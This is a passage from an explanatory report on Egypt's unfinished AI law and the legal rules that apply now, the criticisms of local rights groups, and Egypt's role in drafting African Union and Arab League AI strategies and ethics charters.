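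The strategy of January 2025 described the law as being in its "final development phase", and the official description had barely changed 22 months later. A member of parliament, Amira Saber, had proposed a bill of 24 articles in May 2024, and in August 2025 the head of the House communications committee announced that the government had prepared a new draft, according to AFTE. On 3 November 2026 the newspaper Youm7 reported that work on the final wording was under way.

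Members of parliament seem to be losing patience. On 22 November Bassam al-Sawaf submitted a separate bill on digital education and the uses of AI, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto. In his explanatory note, he argues that pupils should be introduced to programming and AI before university. According to headlines in Shorouk, Osama Madkour called the next day for faster legislation on AI in government administration, and Sahar Nasr asked on 24 November for a legal and institutional framework. Shorouk also reported that the Senate spent those two days on a study of AI in managing the economy and then sent it to the president.

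The regulator depends on the law. Egypt currently has no AI regulator with direct enforcement powers, according to Legal 500. Existing authorities for personal data, telecommunications, banking, other financial services and consumer protection each apply their own rules.

### Which laws apply now

The Personal Data Protection Law of 2020 matters most for AI. A company generally needs a person's consent and a licence or permit to process personal data, and Legal 500 notes that the law makes no exception for data that is already public. A developer who collects Egyptians' social media posts to train a model therefore needs a legal basis and official permission. Parliament had given the ministry six months to issue the detailed regulations, but the ministry did not issue them until November 2025. Companies then had until 1 November 2026 to comply.

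Even if Egypt's data protection law were working, it would do little for someone refused a loan by a bank's software. The law covers customers of non-bank lending apps but excludes bank customers, whose data falls under separate confidentiality rules. Egyptian law also has no equivalent of the European Union's rule against important decisions made solely by a machine.

The applicant could sue under the Civil Code, but would normally have to prove fault, damage and causation, which is hard when nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. However, under one article, whoever controls a thing needing special care is presumed liable for the harm it causes. According to the think tank's 2024 study, this applies to the operators of AI systems.

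The consumer protection law makes suppliers liable for defective products, and a contract can't remove that protection. The cybercrime law of 2018 punishes unauthorised access and damage to data, and holds administrators criminally liable if their negligence exposes a system to such attacks. That law would help against a hacker who broke into the bank's software, but not against unfair software that works as designed.

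Egypt has at least one binding rule written for AI. In 2024 the Financial Regulatory Authority, which supervises financial services outside banking, issued a decree on robo-advisers, programs that recommend or make investments. A firm must check that the service suits the client, and the client may stop automated transactions. The decree covers a small field, but unlike the charter, it gives clients rules they can enforce.

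### The council's report for early 2026

According to Legal 500, the council must report to the Prime Minister every six months, and the report then goes to the president. The report for the first half of 2026 covers the Karnak language model, an assistant for the judiciary and more than 40 applications in government and banking. The technology pillar has evidently moved faster than the governance pillar, which still has no law or regulator.

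The number of applications is not one of the goals for 2030, and it doesn't measure how many people use them or how often they fail. In the second strategy, the Egyptian government lists among its past achievements speech recognition for Egyptian Arabic with 94.1% accuracy, which it calls the highest in the world for that accent. It says the system has already helped to produce court minutes. The government doesn't state whether the accuracy figure counts words or letters, or which speakers it tested.

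### The objections of AFTE and Masaar

AFTE objects mainly to the pace of expansion. The second strategy extends AI to the courts, energy, transport, tourism and other fields, and AFTE asks what results from the first strategy justify this. It cites the OECD's advice to begin with a few low-risk uses and expand only after a careful assessment. AFTE somewhat overstates the change, because the first strategy already covered manufacturing and economic planning as well as farming and health. Its question is still fair, because a list of finished products, such as the speech engine, does not show whether they worked.

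The council's list of uses for AI in the courts includes helping judges with drafting and assessing claims against the law and earlier cases. AFTE considers these tasks too serious to hand to a machine without a wide public debate, particularly since the strategy doesn't explain what decisions would follow from them. The government's main safeguard is the charter's rule that humans make the final decision, but a busy judge may change little of a well-written draft.

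The list also includes processing public opinion and analysing its sentiment. AFTE argues that in a country where the state controls public debate, such a service could become a tool for monitoring citizens. A government can have harmless reasons for this analysis, such as learning what people think of a bus service, but the council includes the interior ministry and the intelligence service and has no civil society members, so no member is responsible for asking where the analysis goes.

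The council named the experts who contributed to the first strategy, but in the second it thanks independent experts and private companies without naming them. The public appears mainly as an audience. One initiative includes "positive" AI news, a media campaign, and surveys of public attitudes meant to make AI marketing more successful. The surveys could just as well help the council decide which uses of AI people want.

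Masaar, another Egyptian rights group, called regulation an urgent necessity in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Egypt*. Its *Sectoral Governance of AI as an Alternative to a Comprehensive Law* opposed a single AI law for the time being. The two positions are compatible because Masaar wants binding rules for each sector, starting with sensitive ones such as healthcare.

Masaar argues that hospitals and newspapers pose such different problems that a single law would either burden both or exempt so much that it protected nobody. It also argues that fixed definitions would quickly go out of date and that the paperwork would fall hardest on start-ups and universities. It fears that the government would rush a law through to impress foreign partners, and that the law could legitimise mass surveillance.

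Masaar cites Egypt's record with technology laws as evidence. Some went unenforced, and the authorities used others, including the cybercrime law, to restrict rights. The main example of an unenforced law, the data protection law, has since received its regulations, but the five-year wait still supports Masaar's point that passing a law is only the first step.

The government takes the opposite view. Its strategy calls a thorough regulatory framework "necessary", and it wants a law that makes the most of AI's economic benefits while protecting citizens from high-risk or prohibited systems. Still, the two positions overlap. The March 2026 governance framework already leaves oversight to each field's regulators, and Masaar also wants obligations to rise with risk. Under its proposal, low-impact systems would need only registration and disclosure, while high-impact ones would need independent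 review, an emergency shutdown and guaranteed compensation for people they harm.

The decree on robo-advisers shows that a sector regulator can write a useful rule without waiting for parliament. But Masaar also wants some protections to apply everywhere, including a right to appeal and bans on mass surveillance and large-scale facial recognition. Masaar still needs a general law, even a short one, for these protections, because neither the financial regulator nor the health ministry can forbid the police to use facial recognition.

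## Egypt in African and Arab AI governance

The council's duties include regional cooperation, an area in which Egypt had ambitions before its first strategy. That strategy, the Government of Egypt's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), promised to lead "strong stances on AI ethics" in the African Union and the Arab League. The second strategy includes an initiative on global and regional dialogues that seeks unified Arab standards for AI and a common Arab and African position. The OECD database page *African Working Group on AI* summarises the strategy's overall aim as making Egypt "a regional leader".

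### What the two organisations can require

The African Union has 55 member states. A committee of communications ministers prepares its digital policies, and its Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, adopts them. The Arab League leaves digital policy to the Council of Arab Ministers of Communications and Information, also known in English as the Arab Telecommunications and Information Council of Ministers (from here on, the Arab ministers' council). In *The UAE chairs the 27th session of the Council of Arab Ministers*, the Emirati telecoms regulator (TDRA) calls the council the "supreme executive body" for developing the sector in the Arab world.

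The Arab ministers' council adopted its AI ethics charter only as a "guiding and advisory framework", so governments have no obligation to follow it. An assistant secretary-general of the Arab League described it that way in Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Participates in 29th Session of Arab Ministers of Communications and Information*.

The African Union can write binding treaties, but they take a long time to come into force. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, did so only in June 2023. The Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which is not a treaty, makes member states responsible for "domesticating" it through their own national strategies.

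*Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) argues that this duty is unclear, because some passages ask only for national strategies while others ask for new laws and institutions. It quotes Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the African Union Commission, who told ministers that the strategy would serve as an "advocacy instrument" in negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement of September 2024. The paper concludes that governing AI within Africa was not the strategy's main purpose. Its argument is persuasive about the timing, but a document meant for negotiations wouldn't need a five-year timetable like the strategy's, which sets national strategies and governance frameworks for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027 and core projects from 2028.

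### From Sharm El Sheikh to the continental strategy

Egypt raised AI in the African Union less than a month before its cabinet approved a national AI council. In October 2019, Talaat opened a meeting of African communications ministers in Sharm El Sheikh and called for an expert group to develop a common African approach to AI and a framework for building skills, according to the African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019). In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), the ministers asked member states to set up a working group to study a common stance, a skills framework and an AI think tank. Talaat had proposed the first two, which is the clearest sign of Egyptian influence in any African AI text.

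It helped that Egypt was the host and that its president was chairing the African Union that year. Egypt had also just begun a two-year term as chair of the ministers' committee, but that post is weak evidence of its standing in AI because the chair rotates between regions. Central Africa ceded it to North Africa, which nominated Egypt.

The working group, which Egypt chaired, first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies*. Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt compared their approaches, and the group discussed an African strategy. Intelligent CIO Africa counts that session as a consultation and dates the first proper meeting, held online, to February 2021. The two meetings mainly produced a common African position on AI.

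After that, Yilma and Wodajo found little news of the group. In May 2022 it emerged that a different body, the African Union's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, was drafting a continental strategy with the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. The panel held a workshop in Kigali, Rwanda, in early 2023 to "finalise the drafting", according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023).

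It was not final. In November 2023 the communications ministers approved a "conceptual framework", and the Executive Council then told the African Union Commission, the organisation's permanent administration, to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and circulated a draft in May. The Executive Council adopted the strategy at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Yilma and Wodajo describe the process as "rushed and opaque" and think the text was largely written in those last few months.

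### Who wrote it

In November 2024, Talaat said that Egypt had led about 20 African countries in drafting the strategy since 2019, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The African Union describes a smaller role for the working group. In the notice for its *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the Commission says that it set up the group itself to "support and guide" the work. The strategy's acknowledgements credit Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, with leading the work and her staff with coordinating it. Eleven members of the working group appear in a long list of contributors, without their countries. UNESCO provided technical support and, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), money. Abou-Zeid is Egyptian,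 but as a commissioner she worked for the African Union, not the Egyptian government.

Both accounts could be true if the working group advised and the Commission wrote the text. Still, "leading" the drafting overstates an advisory role, especially since the group seems to have done little while another panel produced a draft.

The text doesn't settle the matter. At its first session in Cairo, the working group discussed an AI observatory and an indicator of countries' readiness for AI. The 2024 strategy includes plans for an African readiness index and cooperation with regional observatories. It also favours locally produced data and respect for local customs, as Egypt's 2023 charter does. But none of these ideas is distinctively Egyptian. UNESCO has its own method for assessing readiness, an African observatory on responsible AI has had Canadian and Swedish support since 2022, and most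 countries that buy foreign AI would like it to work on local data.

Other provisions go well beyond what Egypt does. The continental strategy recommends independent institutions that oversee AI, enforce standards and give people a way to obtain redress. It calls for public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of incidents and how to complain. It also calls on governments to consult civil society openly when they write national strategies. Egypt has no independent AI regulator, and its council has no seat for civil society. Egypt probably did not write these passages, but they could be useful to Egyptian groups such as AFTE, which can now quote them to a government that says it led the drafting.

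### African bodies since 2024

Egypt still chaired the working group in November 2024, when it hosted a three-day meeting with the OECD on carrying out the strategy. The topics included principles for an African AI charter. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a study of 99 African Union documents from 2017 to 2024, dates a proposal for a pan-African charter on ethical AI to 2018, so that idea didn't start with Egypt's group either. Turobov found "non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts" and fragmented coordination in the Union's work on AI. The two separate efforts to draft a continental strategy fit that description.

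The next large initiative came from Kigali. On 4 April 2025, 52 African states, including Egypt, signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025). They promised a $60 billion fund for AI and supported a scientific panel and an Africa AI Council. The council comes under the steering committee of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy across the continent. The African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, co-chair that committee. The declaration supports the continental strategy but gives no role to the working group that Egypt chaired.

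In May 2025 Ethiopia hosted a policy dialogue on AI with participants from more than 40 African countries, according to the African Union (2025). Egypt made a more practical offer in 2026, when Hindy announced an AI training programme for Egyptian institutions and partners in Arab and African countries. He announced it at the council's first meeting under its new mandate, Cairo Governorate reported. Training is a modest form of influence, but officials who learn to assess AI systems with Egyptian methods may keep using them.

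### The Arab team and the committee that followed

Egypt's role is easier to trace in the Arab League. In December 2019 the Arab ministers' council adopted an Egyptian proposal for an Arab AI team, according to DataGuidance. The team was to write a unified Arab strategy, adopt regulatory frameworks and advise member states on using them.

Hoda Baraka, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister, chaired its eleventh meeting in June 2025. The agenda included the final draft of an Arab code of AI ethics and an action plan for the Arab strategy, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2025). The federation, which took part, warned that even a good strategy would achieve little without stable institutions to implement it. It wanted an Arab AI alliance with a permanent secretariat and reliable funding.

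Talaat also proposed a stronger institution, an Arab Council of Ministers for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, on 27 August 2025, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Proposes Arab AI Council to Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2025). At a session in Cairo in January 2026, the Arab ministers' council instead created a permanent committee under its own authority. The committee gives AI a regular place in the Arab League but probably has less political weight than a new council of ministers would have had.

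The new committee held its founding meetings in Cairo in May, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026). At a meeting in Tunisia on 31 July, Egypt won the chairs of two of the committee's six working groups, on AI governance and quantum computing. Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026) presents this as a sign of Arab trust in Egypt. Each group elects its own chair. The article, which comes from an Egyptian news agency, names no rival candidates and gives no vote count, so it is hard to tell how much competition there was.

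| Arab text | Group responsible | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Arab AI team, chaired by Egypt | A strategy, which Talaat described as endorsed by August 2025 |
| AI ethics charter | Arab AI team, chaired by Egypt | An advisory charter, adopted in January 2026 |
| Guidance framework for AI governance, with technical tools and ways to put the ethics charter into effect | AI governance group, chaired by Egypt | A mandate |
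| Quantum computing strategy | Quantum computing group, chaired by Egypt | A mandate |

The date of the ethics charter is slightly uncertain. In August 2025, five months before the Arab ministers' council adopted it, Talaat said the Arab League had already endorsed it. Different parts of the League may have approved it at different times.

The quantum group will also develop applications, follow research abroad and study quantum methods for cybersecurity. Egypt has less experience to offer in this field than in AI governance. Its own quantum strategy was still an outline in September 2026, so Egypt may have to develop it alongside the Arab one.

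### Holding the chair and shaping the text

A chair can set the agenda, call meetings and decide when a draft is ready, and Egypt has had that kind of influence. Within a three-month period in 2019, it proposed an African group and an Arab team, and both organisations agreed. A chair's influence matters more in bodies that can't compel their members, because a subject can easily be dropped if no government keeps organising meetings about it. The Arab team met at least eleven times and delivered an ethics charter, a better record than that of many international working groups.

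Egypt has also acted as a link with outside experts. It had already adhered to the OECD AI Principles, and the OECD helped African officials during the drafting of the continental strategy, including at a meeting in Paris in March 2024. At the November meeting, OECD analyst Lucia Russo acknowledged Egypt's leadership in shaping the strategy. Her remark is some evidence of Egypt's role, although she was speaking at an event Egypt hosted and the OECD works closely with the ministry. Yilma and Wodajo are more critical of the OECD's involvement. They think much of the strategy follows Western concepts and doubt that it expresses a common African position. If Egypt helped to bring those concepts in, it influenced the text, but not quite in the way its own strategies promise.

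Other states also have a claim to lead. Rwanda hosted the 2023 drafting workshop and the 2025 summit, and the Kigali declaration came with a proposed $60 billion fund and a new council. Neither the proposed fund nor Rwanda's role as host proves that it wrote the terms, so the same caution applies to Rwanda as to Egypt. But Rwanda has shown that an African government can win support for an AI text from nearly the whole continent without chairing the African Union's working group.

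The United Arab Emirates has chaired the Arab ministers' council itself, at a session where ministers unanimously supported a common Arab approach to posts in international organisations. TDRA's account doesn't link the Emirati chairmanship to any AI text, so Egypt has the stronger claim on the Arab strategy and ethics charter. However, the UAE has more AI capacity, even by the Egyptian council's scoring, and other governments may copy a country whose systems they admire even if no committee advises them to.

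A government can also lead by passing a law that its neighbours copy. Ethiopia was finalising an AI bill in 2025 that would ban some systems and impose criminal penalties, and its AI institute already has a mandate to regulate private research and development. Egypt has neither such a law nor such a regulator. This weakens its position as chair of a group on AI governance, because it can offer other Arab states guidelines but little experience of enforcing them.

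The Arab ethics charter would be the best place to look for Egypt's influence on wording. Egypt's 2023 charter came first and has some unusual guidelines, such as the demand that foreign companies train their models on local data. If the Arab charter repeats that demand, it very likely came from Egypt. The Arab governance framework can be checked the same way. Risk tiers would be weak evidence of Egyptian influence, because the European Union uses them too, but Egypt's "dual check" would be much stronger evidence.
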